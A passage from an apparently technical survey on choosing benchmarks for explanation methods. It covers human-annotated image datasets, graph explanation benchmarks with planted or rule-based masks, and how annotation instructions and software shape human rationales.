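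The origin of these boxes is unclear too. Zhang and colleagues took the images from SIXray, a collection of more than a million X-rays from subway stations, and write that they reused the annotations of experienced security inspectors. But Miao, Xie and colleagues (2019) write in *SIXray* that the inspectors recorded only whether each type of item was present. Miao and colleagues added boxes themselves to test how well models could locate objects, and they mention doing so only for the test sets, which contain a fifth of the images. But Security-XAI has boxes for all 8,827 of its positive images. The extra boxes may come from a later release of SIXray, but an evaluator should check before calling them expert annotations.

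Cancer-XAI has a more serious flaw, which is that its healthy scans come from the Cancer Imaging Archive and its tumour scans from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. If the two collections differ in scanner settings or image processing, a classifier could separate them without detecting a tumour, and a faithful explanation of it would then score badly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that combining sources could introduce bias. The dataset is also small, with about 42 tumour images in the 15% used for testing.

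The two datasets with purpose-made markings also have problems. Almost any part of a photograph of a rainforest shows that the scene is natural, so two sensible annotators could mark different trees. Zhang and colleagues warn that the markings in Gender-XAI may contain annotators' biases and that the task itself may reinforce stereotypes.

### Evidence drawn to justify an answer

Action-XAI's markings come from ACT-X, which Park, Hendricks and colleagues created together with VQA-X in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018). Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, outlined the evidence for a given answer. The task was the same in VQA-X, but in ACT-X the answer was the name of an activity. The ACT-X markings are therefore human explanations, and "foreground extraction" is the wrong description.

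Action-XAI cannot have a marking for each of its 11,511 images, because ACT-X has only 6,000 drawn annotations. At three per image, these cover about 2,000 of ACT-X's 18,030 images, which show 397 activities. In *MEGL*, a paper on training classifiers with explanations, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use an ACT-X subset with the same number of images and classes as Action-XAI, and count 1,185 images with visual explanations. Anyone who downloads Action-XAI should count the masks before planning an evaluation.

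VQA-X has 32,886 question-answer pairs about 28,180 photographs. Park and colleagues wanted to avoid questions such as what colour a banana is, because people find it hard to explain an answer like "yellow". They favoured questions that earlier annotators thought only someone aged nine or older could answer. VQA-X also has 6,000 drawn annotations. In both datasets these cover only validation and test images, while the training images have written explanations. The drawn annotations are therefore suitable for testing explanations but not for training a model to produce them.

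An advantage of asking for evidence is that annotators can mark the setting as well as the main object. Road biking and mountain biking both involve a bicycle and a helmet, but differ in whether the cyclist is on a road or a mountain path, which an outline of the cyclist would leave out. But annotators can't draw some kinds of evidence. One VQA-X question is whether the water is calm. Part of the reason for answering yes is that there are no waves, and an annotator can mark the water but not the absence of waves.

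Park and colleagues tested the attention maps of two connected models by measuring their rank correlation with the drawings. The first model answered the question or named the activity. The second received that answer, computed a separate attention map and wrote a justification. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

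| Attention map | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gives the answer | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Model that writes the justification | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Learning to write justifications evidently helped the second model find what people regard as the evidence. But the first model had already chosen the answer using a different attention map, so the higher scores do not show that the answer depended on this evidence. On ACT-X, the first model's map was further from the human drawings, by earth mover's distance, than a map that spread attention evenly over the image. Earth mover's distance measures how much highlighting has to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other.

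### Averaging the masks of ten people

For *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten people per image to outline the areas that explain the target object. Their benchmark has 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, which is also the source of Object-XAI, and 100 from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both sets cover 20 classes. The benchmark also includes 400 texts with marked words.

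The ten drawings for an image combine into one graded mask, in which a pixel has a higher value if more people marked it. For animals, people were more likely to mark the face than the rest of the body, a difference that an outline of a whole cat doesn't show.

Mohseni and colleagues also deleted any marked pixels outside the object's exact outline, to correct for unsteady hands. This makes the masks tidier but also removes any background that an annotator included on purpose, so the water under a boat, for example, can never count as evidence in this benchmark.

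One study tested whether graded masks are better than outlines, using 100 images of cats and dogs. It explained a classifier's predictions with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer of an image network to produce a coarse heatmap. The study scored each heatmap against the graded mask and against the outline, and 200 people rated heatmaps from 1 to 10. The mask and outline scores were strongly correlated (0.896), but the mask scores had a higher correlation with people's ratings (0.428) than the outline scores did (0.268).

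The graded masks therefore predict people's ratings of heatmaps better, at least for cats and dogs, but neither reference predicts them well. This is partly because the ratings are biased. People objected more when a heatmap missed part of the animal than when it highlighted the background. No one gave any heatmap less than 3, even though several had very low scores against both references. Most of these low-scoring heatmaps highlighted only one animal in a picture that contained more than one.

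*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) describes an earlier benchmark with more demanding instructions. Ten people used a stylus to draw on 100 ImageNet photographs, marking either the area most important for recognising the object or the part without which they could not recognise it. Compared with these drawings, LIME's explanations had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.39, so they covered more than half of what people had marked, but most of what they highlighted was outside the marked areas.

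### Uncovering a blurred image

A person who draws a mask has already seen the whole picture and has to judge which parts mattered. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) tried to observe this more directly in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. To build their dataset, VQA-HAT, they showed people a blurred photograph and a question, and people sharpened regions by rubbing them with the mouse. They tested three versions of the task, then showed the partly sharpened images to new people and asked the same questions.

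| What the first person saw | Accuracy of the new people |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and correct answer | 78.7% |
| The same, plus the original sharp image | 71.2% |
| (New people saw the whole image sharp) | 80.0% |

In the first version, some people stopped too early. Asked how many players were visible, someone might uncover two, answer "two", and never find the third. Giving people the answer solved this, because they kept looking until they had found all three. Also showing them the sharp image made the results worse. Das and colleagues found this version counterintuitive, since people had to imagine what someone who couldn't see the original would need.

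The second version worked best. Its instructions were to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer the question. A map made this way shows a region that is sufficient for a person to answer, but not that the region is necessary, because the same answer may be visible elsewhere in the picture. Park and colleagues also criticize the maps for including places that people uncovered while still searching. They consider their own drawn masks more precise, though they compared only a few examples because the two datasets share few images.

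VQA-HAT is much larger than VQA-X's set of drawings. About 800 workers produced its attention maps, which cover 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. Its size makes it more useful for training a model to attend to the regions that people use.

Das and colleagues compared the maps with the attention of several question-answering models, again using rank correlation. The best model reached 0.264, while different people's maps for the same question correlated at 0.623. Surprisingly, a program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer scored higher than the models, at 0.497.

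This program did well mostly because interesting things tend to be near the middle of a photograph. An artificial map that highlights the centre of every image correlated at 0.458 with the human maps, well above any of the question-answering models. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.063 and the best question-answering model's to 0.114. Evaluations on VQA-HAT should include a centre map as a baseline, because an explanation method could score 0.4 just by highlighting the middle of the picture.

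### Collecting clicks through a game

ClickMe is an online game in which players select the parts of an ImageNet photograph that would best help a computer partner recognise the object. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) reports that the game produced nearly half a million maps, far more than any other dataset in this section. Follow-up experiments indicated that the selected parts were enough for people to categorise images quickly, so ClickMe maps, like VQA-HAT maps, show evidence that is sufficient for a person.

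The players mostly chose parts of the object rather than its surroundings. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that they favoured the "front" or "face" of an object, whereas an outline marks every part equally. This agrees with what Mohseni and colleagues found for animals. ClickMe is therefore a better reference than outlines for a classifier that must separate similar classes, although the players did not necessarily choose the features that distinguish breeds.

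Both works found a conflict between accuracy on ImageNet and similarity to people. In *Sparks of Explainability*, standard networks trade off accuracy against how closely their importance maps match ClickMe. The trade-off remained when the researchers reduced the maps to a much coarser resolution, so fine detail alone doesn't explain it. The closest match came from the neural harmonizer, a training method that rewards a network for matching human maps.

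The trade-off matters when someone uses ClickMe to compare explanations of different models. A more accurate network may get a lower score because it relies on features that people don't use. It is better to compare explanation methods on the same network.

### Recording where people look

Eye tracking doesn't require people to know or report which parts of an image they used, but the results depend heavily on what they are doing at the time. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI* (2022), found this when they built the Human Saliency Benchmark. Twenty people first looked freely at 160 images, eight from each of 20 classes, with five seconds per image. In a second session they saw the same images with labels and typed an explanation of why each label fitted. Their gaze was more concentrated when they were explaining, and less of it fell on things unrelated to the labelled object. Gaze data from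 free viewing is therefore a poor substitute for gaze data recorded during explanation, though it is much easier to find.

Another 42 people then did the explanation task. Yang and colleagues sorted all 62 participants into two groups by their eye movements. An "explorative" group of 47 looked at many features of each object, and a "focused" group of 15 looked at only a few. Two data scientists rated the typed explanations, and people with a more explorative gaze tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48, controlling for English proficiency). The benchmark uses only the explorative group's gaze.

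This is a sensible way to exclude people who barely looked at the image, but the remaining gaze data can still include features that someone looked at, decided were irrelevant and never mentioned. A gaze map is best understood as a record of what people inspected while preparing an explanation.

Since eye tracking is expensive, Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict the gaze maps. Its predictions for images left out of training had a correlation of 0.88 with the real maps. They then used the model to predict maps for 1,000 other ImageNet photographs and compared three explanation methods with these predictions. RISE matched them best, followed by Grad-CAM and then guided backpropagation, a gradient method that mostly highlights edges. This ranking is tentative because nobody's gaze was recorded for these photographs. They also came from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas the correlation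 of 0.88 was measured on images from the same 20 classes that the model was trained on.

Gaze poses a further problem in medicine because one look at an image can serve several diagnoses. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the gaze of five radiologists as they examined chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But the analysis did not separate the maps by diagnosis, so it cannot show whether Grad-CAM highlighted the right place for a particular diagnosis.

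### Chest X-rays with a human benchmark

CheXlocalize has a separate marking for each diagnosis. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined the relevant region for every finding present in an X-ray. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) lists ten types of finding, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and support devices. The validation set has 234 X-rays from 200 patients, and the test set has 668 from 500 patients.

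The dataset's most useful feature is that it includes radiologists' results on the same test used to score saliency maps. For each finding, the radiologists marked the single most representative point, which counts as a hit if it falls inside the reference outline. An evaluator can then compare a method's hit rate with the radiologists' rather than with an unrealistic 100%.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) made this comparison for 520 findings, using the highest point of the Grad-CAM map for two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

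| Source of the point | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM on the convolutional network, DenseNet-121 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM on the transformer, ViT-B/16 | 0.381 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but hit rates alone can't show whether the classifiers or Grad-CAM caused it. The researchers call Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the transformer.

Hit rates also depended strongly on the finding. On X-rays from another hospital, where the references were boxes, the convolutional network's map located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, but its hit rate across all findings was only 48.7%. An enlarged heart is big and near the middle of the image, so a map that always pointed to the centre might also do well. An average over all findings can therefore hide complete failure on the small ones.

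Even an expert outline may not contain all the evidence. Radiologists usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest. An outline of the heart shows where the finding is, but doesn't include the chest width needed for the comparison.

### Rating finished explanations

People can also judge explanations that a method has already produced, instead of marking images. Mohseni and Ragan point out that these judgments apply only to the explanations people saw, and that seeing an explanation may bias their judgment. But an annotated image can be used to test any number of later methods.

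The largest collection of ratings is PASTA, by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2026). It has about 633,000 ratings from 24 people, covering 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods. Some methods produce saliency maps, while others explain a prediction through named concepts. A pixel mask cannot be used to score a list of concepts, so ratings allow comparisons that none of the datasets above supports.

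Raters answered six questions about each explanation. The first was whether it was consistent with how they would explain the predicted class themselves, which is close to what a human mask measures. The others concerned trust, ease of understanding, whether people of different backgrounds would understand it, and how much it changed when the image was altered. An explanation can rate well on one question and poorly on another. If a model predicts "cat" and the map highlights a dog, the map is easy to understand but is not how a person would explain "cat".

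People generally preferred saliency maps to explanations based on concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model, the PASTA-score, to predict human ratings so that they wouldn't have to be collected for every new method. On the first question, the best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.84 for an individual rater, so the PASTA-score is a rough substitute for asking people.

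They also adjusted RISE to produce maps with a higher PASTA-score. In one example, choosing the map by PASTA-score alone raised the score from 4.13 to 4.32, but a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The map highlighted irrelevant regions and left out others. In a second example, faithfulness barely changed. The first example shows that a method can become more appealing while describing the model less accurately, but two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

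Kazmierczak and colleagues noticed that the highest-scoring saliency maps did not always cover the whole object, and suggested that object outlines may be inadequate for judging such maps. This is weak evidence on its own because the scores are a model's predictions of what people like, but it fits the ClickMe maps and the ten-person masks, in which people also favoured some parts of an object over others.

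### Which dataset to use

For a classifier of everyday objects, the 1,000 PASCAL VOC images with ten-annotator masks are a good first choice. ClickMe is better for evaluations that need many more images or use ImageNet classes. Neither is suitable when the surroundings are legitimate evidence, as they often are for activities. ACT-X is better in that case, preferably from the original release rather than Saliency-Bench.

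VQA-X is the natural test set for models that answer questions about photographs, and VQA-HAT can supply training data. For chest X-rays, CheXlocalize has expert outlines and a human benchmark. Evaluators should report results for each finding separately. The Human Saliency Benchmark has only 160 images, so it is more useful for studying how people explain labels than for ranking methods that perform similarly.

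Saliency-Bench is convenient because one program loads all eight datasets. Its users should report a separate result for each dataset, since an average would mix regions drawn to explain a label with boxes around weapons and outlines of whole cats. They should also leave out Cancer-XAI unless they can show that the classifier detects tumours rather than the source of the scan.

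## Choosing a graph benchmark: marked nodes, edges and subgraphs

Almost none of the reference explanations for graphs are human annotations. People can mark the evidence in a review or a photograph because they understand what they see, but they can't interpret most graphs by looking at them. One dataset in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) is a network of 1,000 clients of a German bank, with 22,242 links between clients whose accounts are similar. Nobody could look at this network and mark the links that make one client a bad credit risk.

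Chemists can interpret a molecule, but their time is expensive and they may disagree. Most benchmarks therefore use evidence that their makers planted, or chemical groups that a program marked according to a rule.

### What an explanation of a graph marks

A graph neural network repeatedly combines the numbers attached to each node with those of its neighbours. It can then predict a property of a single node, such as a client's credit risk, or of the whole graph, such as a molecule's toxicity.

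GNNExplainer returns a small part of the graph and a few of the node features, which are the numbers attached to each node. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a model predicts that someone will take up basketball. The explanation might mark the friends who enjoy ball games (nodes), the friendships that connect them to the person (edges), and the hobbies entry in their profiles (a feature).

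When the prediction concerns one node, the marked subgraph is usually connected, because information can reach that node only along edges. When it concerns a whole graph, the evidence can be in separate pieces. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the explanation should be a single chemical group. This would wrongly drop one group if the label depended on two groups at opposite ends of a molecule.

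Some benchmarks have masks only for nodes, so evaluators have to convert edge scores to node scores. They commonly do this by giving half of each edge's score to each of its two nodes. If a method correctly highlights a bond between a marked and an unmarked atom, the unmarked atom then gets half of the bond's score.

Single atoms may also be the wrong unit. According to *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), chemists typically reason about fragments such as rings and side chains. An evaluator can average the atom scores within each fragment, as with token scores within a sentence.

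### Planted motifs

Ying and colleagues built the best-known test, BA-Shapes, by attaching 80 "houses" (five-node squares with triangular roofs) to a random network of 300 nodes and then adding some random edges. The model predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all the houses, and the reference explanation is the house. Two similar datasets attach six-node cycles or three-by-three grids to a tree.

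ShapeGGen, by Agarwal and colleagues, generates larger and more varied datasets. Its standard version has 13,150 nodes, and a node's label depends on whether one or two houses touch its immediate neighbourhood. The dataset has separate masks for nodes, edges and features. Four of the eleven features are related to the label and the others are noise.

ShapeGGen's explanations are probably not unique, although Agarwal and colleagues say they are. A model could rely on the features related to the label and largely ignore the houses. The paper also defines the node mask to cover every house node within three steps, including parts of houses too far away to affect the label.

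### Chemical rules applied by a program

For molecules, it matters whether the rule that marks the evidence also determines the label. In the Benzene dataset, the label is whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and a program marks the ring, so the evidence is planted even though the molecules are real. Fluoride-Carbonyl and Alkane-Carbonyl work the same way but require two chemical groups.

The largest recent benchmark of this type is B-XAIC, introduced in *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025). It has 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks, ranging from detecting a boron atom to deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings. Programs produce the labels and the masks for atoms and bonds.

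In MUTAG, the labels record whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria. Chemists have identified groups of atoms associated with mutations, and a program marks these groups wherever they occur. No expert marked the individual molecules, and a compound can be mutagenic for a reason that these groups don't cover.

The name MUTAG also refers to datasets of different sizes. Ying and colleagues used 4,337 molecules, while the version in GraphXAI, a software library by Agarwal and colleagues, has 1,768. Agarwal and colleagues kept only molecules whose labels agreed with the presence or absence of five chosen chemical groups. This makes the masks more consistent with the labels, but it removes 59% of the molecules, including those whose labels disagreed with this criterion.

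Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, used longer lists of rules, with 46 for mutations (applied to 6,506 compounds) and 12 for liver damage (applied to 587). The liver dataset shows why an evaluator should check a model's predictions before scoring its explanations. The models were right only 38% to 43% of the time, while always choosing the largest of the three classes would be right about 39% of the time. The explanations nevertheless had an accuracy of 0.835 to 0.938 against the masks. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had detected the relevant relationships, but it is weak evidence when the predictions are so poor.

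They also used pairs of similar molecules with very different properties, and marked the part that differs. *Ground truth explanation dataset for chemical property prediction on molecular graphs* (2022), by Hruska, Zhao and Liu, applies a related idea on a much larger scale. It compares molecules that differ by a change to one atom or bond, according to Hruska Lab's *explainable machine learning* page. The comparisons produced over five million values for the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals. These values suit models that predict a number, but they describe the chemistry, which may differ from what a model has learned.

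### One molecule worked through

4-Nitroaniline is a benzene ring with a nitro group at one end and an amino group, one nitrogen bound to two hydrogens, at the other. It has 16 atoms and 16 bonds. If the rule treats either group as enough to explain the label "mutagenic", a program searches for both groups and produces two masks, each with three atoms and two bonds.

Suppose an explanation method highlights the nitro group and the ring carbon next to it, four atoms and three bonds in total. The explanation's intersection over union (IoU) with each possible mask, counted in atoms or bonds instead of pixels, is as follows.

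| Reference mask | IoU for atoms | IoU for bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Amino group | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups merged | 3/7 = 0.43 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Nitro group and the whole ring | 4/9 = 0.44 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

GraphXAI compares the explanation with each valid mask and keeps the best score, which here is 0.75 for atoms. This is fairer than merging the masks, because a model that recognises the nitro group does not need the amino group. The last row matters because Agarwal and colleagues describe MUTAG's evidence in one place as the chemical groups and in another as carbon rings with these groups. An evaluator should check a few masks to see whether they include the ring.

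### Graphs with human rationales

Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) found no human rationales in existing graph datasets, so to measure plausibility in *BAGEL* they turned the texts in Movie Reviews into graphs. A program first removes common words such as "the". Each remaining word becomes a node, and edges connect words that occur within three words of each other. The nodes inherit the human rationales from the original reviews, which people annotated as text without seeing a graph.

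The rationales in the test set cover 165 words on average, about a third of a typical graph. Rathee and colleagues scored explanations by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random ranking would get about 0.33. Most methods scored between 0.37 and 0.54, so some were barely better than chance.

Grad-CAM's much higher result of 0.67 is suspicious because it is identical for all four models, and Grad-CAM also had the lowest F1 score for every model. If every word has the same score, software that joins the ends of the precision-recall curve with a straight line reports an area of (1 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.67. Anyone who reuses this benchmark should check that the Grad-CAM maps are not constant.

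Experts very rarely mark graphs directly. In the journal version of their study, Rao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods with seven medicinal chemists of varying experience, and concluded that the methods could help chemists identify important parts of molecules. This human comparison is useful, but it does not provide a large dataset of molecules marked by hand.

Some papers use terms that may overstate how much of the annotation was done by humans. For example, *Explainable Molecular Property Prediction* (2024) trains explanations to match "chemists' annotations" on six mutagenicity datasets and one liver toxicity dataset. Such a phrase could mean that chemists marked each molecule or that a program applied their rules, so evaluators should check which. As of 2026, there still seems to be no widely used benchmark for which experts marked every graph.

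### When a smaller subgraph is enough

A mask can contain more evidence than a model needs. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, gave a trained network different parts of the houses in BA-Shapes. The triangle or the square alone was nearly always enough for the network to classify the nodes where the roof meets the walls correctly. An explanation that marks exactly the triangle has an IoU of only 0.6 for nodes and 0.5 for edges, although the model may need nothing else.

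Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend that the reference be the smallest motif that preserves the trained model's prediction. Searching for this motif takes more computation, but the reference then reflects what the model can use.

They also found that the usual score, the area under the ROC curve, made GNNExplainer look too good. This score is the chance that a marked edge ranks above an unmarked one, and it was 0.98 for these nodes, while the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.51. The ROC score is high largely because many of the unmarked edges are easy to rank low.

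In the test, Ying and colleagues also set the size of GNNExplainer's explanation to the size of the planted motif, which a user would not know. When Himmelhuber and colleagues ran the model on only the selected edges, its prediction changed for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18% of those from PGExplainer, a related method. These explanations evidently left out something the prediction depended on.

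### When the model uses another cue

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made a broader criticism in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). According to Agarwal and colleagues, they identified problems including redundant evidence, models too weak to have learned the intended rule, and evidence so obvious that a trivial method can find it. In the first two cases, a faithful explanation can score low because the model did not rely on the planted evidence, and in the third, a useless method can score high.

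Faber and colleagues designed three replacement tests, which their code calls infection, community and saturation. *GraphFramEx* (2022), another evaluation framework, lists accuracies of 0.81 to 1.00 for the models in their study. At 0.81, nearly one prediction in five is wrong, and evaluators should exclude those predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues responded to the third problem by including random explanations in their results. The scores below are IoU for nodes, computed against the best-matching mask when several are valid.

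| Dataset | Best method | Best score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeGGen, standard version | SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.148 |
| Benzene | SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.108 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | Gradient | 0.132 | 0.087 |
| MUTAG | Grad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.044 |

GNNExplainer scored 0.102 on ShapeGGen, which is worse than random. The scores are low partly because every explanation had to contain the top 25% of nodes. MUTAG molecules average about 29 atoms, so an explanation has about seven. Even if these include the whole nitro group, the IoU with that group is only 3/7, or 0.43. Scores on different datasets are therefore not comparable.

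Rathee and colleagues tried to make sure the model had used the planted evidence. In Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, they took papers that a model had misclassified and gave each one ten false links to training papers with its correct label. They then retrained the model and tested explanations only for the papers it now classified correctly, which were 79 of 88 for one common type of graph network. GNNExplainer's 20 highest-ranked nodes included 84% of the falsely linked training papers, compared with 32% for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the input changes from a blank to its actual value.

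A changed prediction is good evidence that the false links mattered, but it doesn't show that all ten were necessary. If three were enough to change it, a faithful explanation could leave out the other seven.

### When there is nothing to mark

A molecule belongs to the class "no boron" because it contains no boron atom, so none of its atoms is better evidence than another. Its mask is therefore empty, and measures that compare marked with unmarked atoms cannot be computed. In B-XAIC, 98% of the molecules have empty masks for the boron task.

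Proszewska and colleagues propose that the correct explanation in such cases gives no atom an unusually high or low score. An explanation passes if no score is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile or below the lower one. For molecules with marked evidence, they use the area under the ROC curve. The results below are averages over the seven tasks for their most accurate type of model. The last row follows from the definitions, not from their experiments.

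| Method | Passes when the mask is empty | ROC area when it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Deconvolution | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The same score for every atom | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The methods that were good at finding a pattern also tended to highlight atoms when the pattern was absent. Averaging the results for these two cases is misleading, because a useless method that scores every atom equally would have the best average. Evaluators should report the two results separately.

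Proszewska and colleagues suspect that the methods fail partly because graph networks spread information between neighbouring atoms, which makes its source hard to locate. They also acknowledge that a model might not have learned the intended rule. This seems unlikely for boron, where the model was almost perfect, but more plausible for harder tasks.

### Which benchmark to use

| Purpose | Dataset | Main caution |
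|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rationales | BAGEL's Movie Reviews graphs | People marked the text, not the graph |
| Finding a known chemical pattern | B-XAIC | Report molecules with empty masks separately |
| Explaining toxicity predictions | MUTAG in GraphXAI | The masks come from a rule, and the selection removed its failures |
| Varying the size or type of evidence | ShapeGGen | The model may use the features instead of the motifs |
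| Explaining a predicted number | Hruska, Zhao and Liu's dataset | The values describe chemistry, not the model |
| A quick check of new code | BA-Shapes | Part of a house can be enough |

B-XAIC is the best starting point for molecules, because it is large and includes cases where no part of the molecule should stand out. BAGEL is the only one of these benchmarks that measures agreement with human annotations, but for a text model it is better to use Movie Reviews directly.

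Explanation methods are worth testing on more than one type of graph network. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) tested twelve methods on eight types, and noted that several earlier comparisons used only one. The choice of network can also determine whether a benchmark is usable. On B-XAIC's task of detecting indole, a pair of fused rings, one type of network had an F1 score of 98% and another only 67%. The second network had not reliably learned to detect indole, so a poor match between an explanation and the mask would be weak evidence against the explanation method.

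## Checking how the annotations were made and how far annotators agree

People mark evidence less consistently than the programs used for graph benchmarks, which apply the same rule to every graph. What people mark in a text depends on their instructions, software and habits, so an evaluator should find out how annotators produced a dataset's rationales before using them to judge an explanation.

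### Partial and exhaustive marking

Annotators leave out a lot of evidence when they aren't asked for all of it, as DeYoung and colleagues found in ERASER's validation data.

| Dataset and annotation | Documents | Share of text marked | Average length of a marked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, ordinary | 150 | 7.45% | 6.6 tokens |
| Movie Reviews, exhaustive | 50 | 19.10% | 12.8 tokens |
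| Evidence Inference, ordinary | 247 | 1.38% | 40.3 tokens |
| Evidence Inference, exhaustive | 81 | 4.47% | 35.2 tokens |

The ordinary and exhaustive figures come from different samples of documents, so the ratios are rough. In the film reviews, exhaustive annotation produced longer phrases and more of them, about 12 per review instead of 8. In the trial reports, it produced about five passages per question instead of one or two.

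Suppose a 774-token review contains 148 tokens of evidence and a partial annotation covers 58 of them, matching the shares in the table. An explanation that highlights exactly those 148 tokens contains no errors, but its precision (the share of highlighted tokens that the annotator marked) is only 58/148, or 0.39. An explanation that highlights just the 58 marked tokens gets a perfect score, although it misses most of the evidence. A third explanation that highlights 58 tokens of real evidence the annotator skipped would score zero.

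It is often unclear which datasets have exhaustive rationales. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) expected e-SNLI's rationales to be exhaustive and FEVER's to be partial. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider e-SNLI's partial because its makers accepted some explanations that marked only one piece of evidence, and they point out that DeYoung and colleagues viewed FEVER differently from Carton and colleagues. They advise against using a dataset's general description to guess whether its rationales are exhaustive.

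Annotators can miss evidence even when the instructions clearly tell them to mark all of it. In WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, annotators were supposed to mark every attack, but Carton and colleagues show a comment in which the annotator marked only one of two. Removing the marked words lowered a classifier's confidence by just 0.001, presumably because the other attack was still there. They also found a FEVER rationale that omits the title of the album whose release date is in question, so the rationale isn't sufficient to verify the claim. An evaluator can look for such problems by marking all the evidence in 20 or 30 texts and comparing the result with the dataset's rationales.

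### How instructions and software change what people mark

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) tested how instructions and software affect annotations. They had 332 participants label the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and mark the words that supported their choice. Each participant did one randomly assigned version of the task, and the results cover 18 people per version.

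Six versions differed only in their instructions. One asked for the most important words and phrases, another asked for "ALL" of them, and two suggested marking 10% to 20% of the review. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, with no significant difference between versions, so asking for all the important words evidently isn't enough to get them all. The share of words marked varied much more between participants than between versions. Under one wording, a quarter of the participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

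The software had a larger effect. When participants could drag the mouse across a phrase, the median share was 14.2%. When they had to click each word separately, it fell to 5.7%, and when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases", it fell to 4.5%. One review contains the phrase "worst movie I have seen". All 18 people in each of these three groups marked "worst", but nine marked the whole phrase with dragging, three without it, and one when the task also asked only for words. An explanation method that picks out single adjectives would therefore score better against rationales from the click-only version than against those from the dragging version.

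Participants almost always agreed on the label. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 1.0 for six of the reviews and at least 0.8 for the rest. It was only about 0.3 for the rationales, even though marking them made the task take about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. Nearly all participants picked the same few words, but many other words were picked by only some of them.

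This tail makes small groups of annotators unreliable. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people marked each word and correlated the counts for different instructions. With all 18 people per version, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.95. With three randomly chosen people per version, they were between 0.56 and 0.65. Many public datasets have three or fewer annotators per text.

Changing the instructions can have a strong effect if it alters the task more than Sullivan and colleagues' changes did. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tested seven versions of the instructions on 100 film review sentences, with three annotators per sentence. Swapping one vague phrase for another, such as "support" for "critical for predicting", had no consistent effect. But annotators marked 21% of the words when told to mark a word if removing it would lower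 their confidence in the label, and 45% when shown examples with long marked phrases. Agreement between annotators was also highest with the removal instruction, while the examples did not improve it.

The annotation instructions also changed which explanation method scored best. The scores measure an explanation's chance-corrected agreement with whichever of the three annotators it matched most closely.

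| Explanation method | Removal test | Examples with long phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Plain gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient against one set of rationales and lower against the other. Chiang and Lee found that most of their results for film reviews did not hold for commonsense questions from CoS-E, so a particular wording may not always favour the same method.

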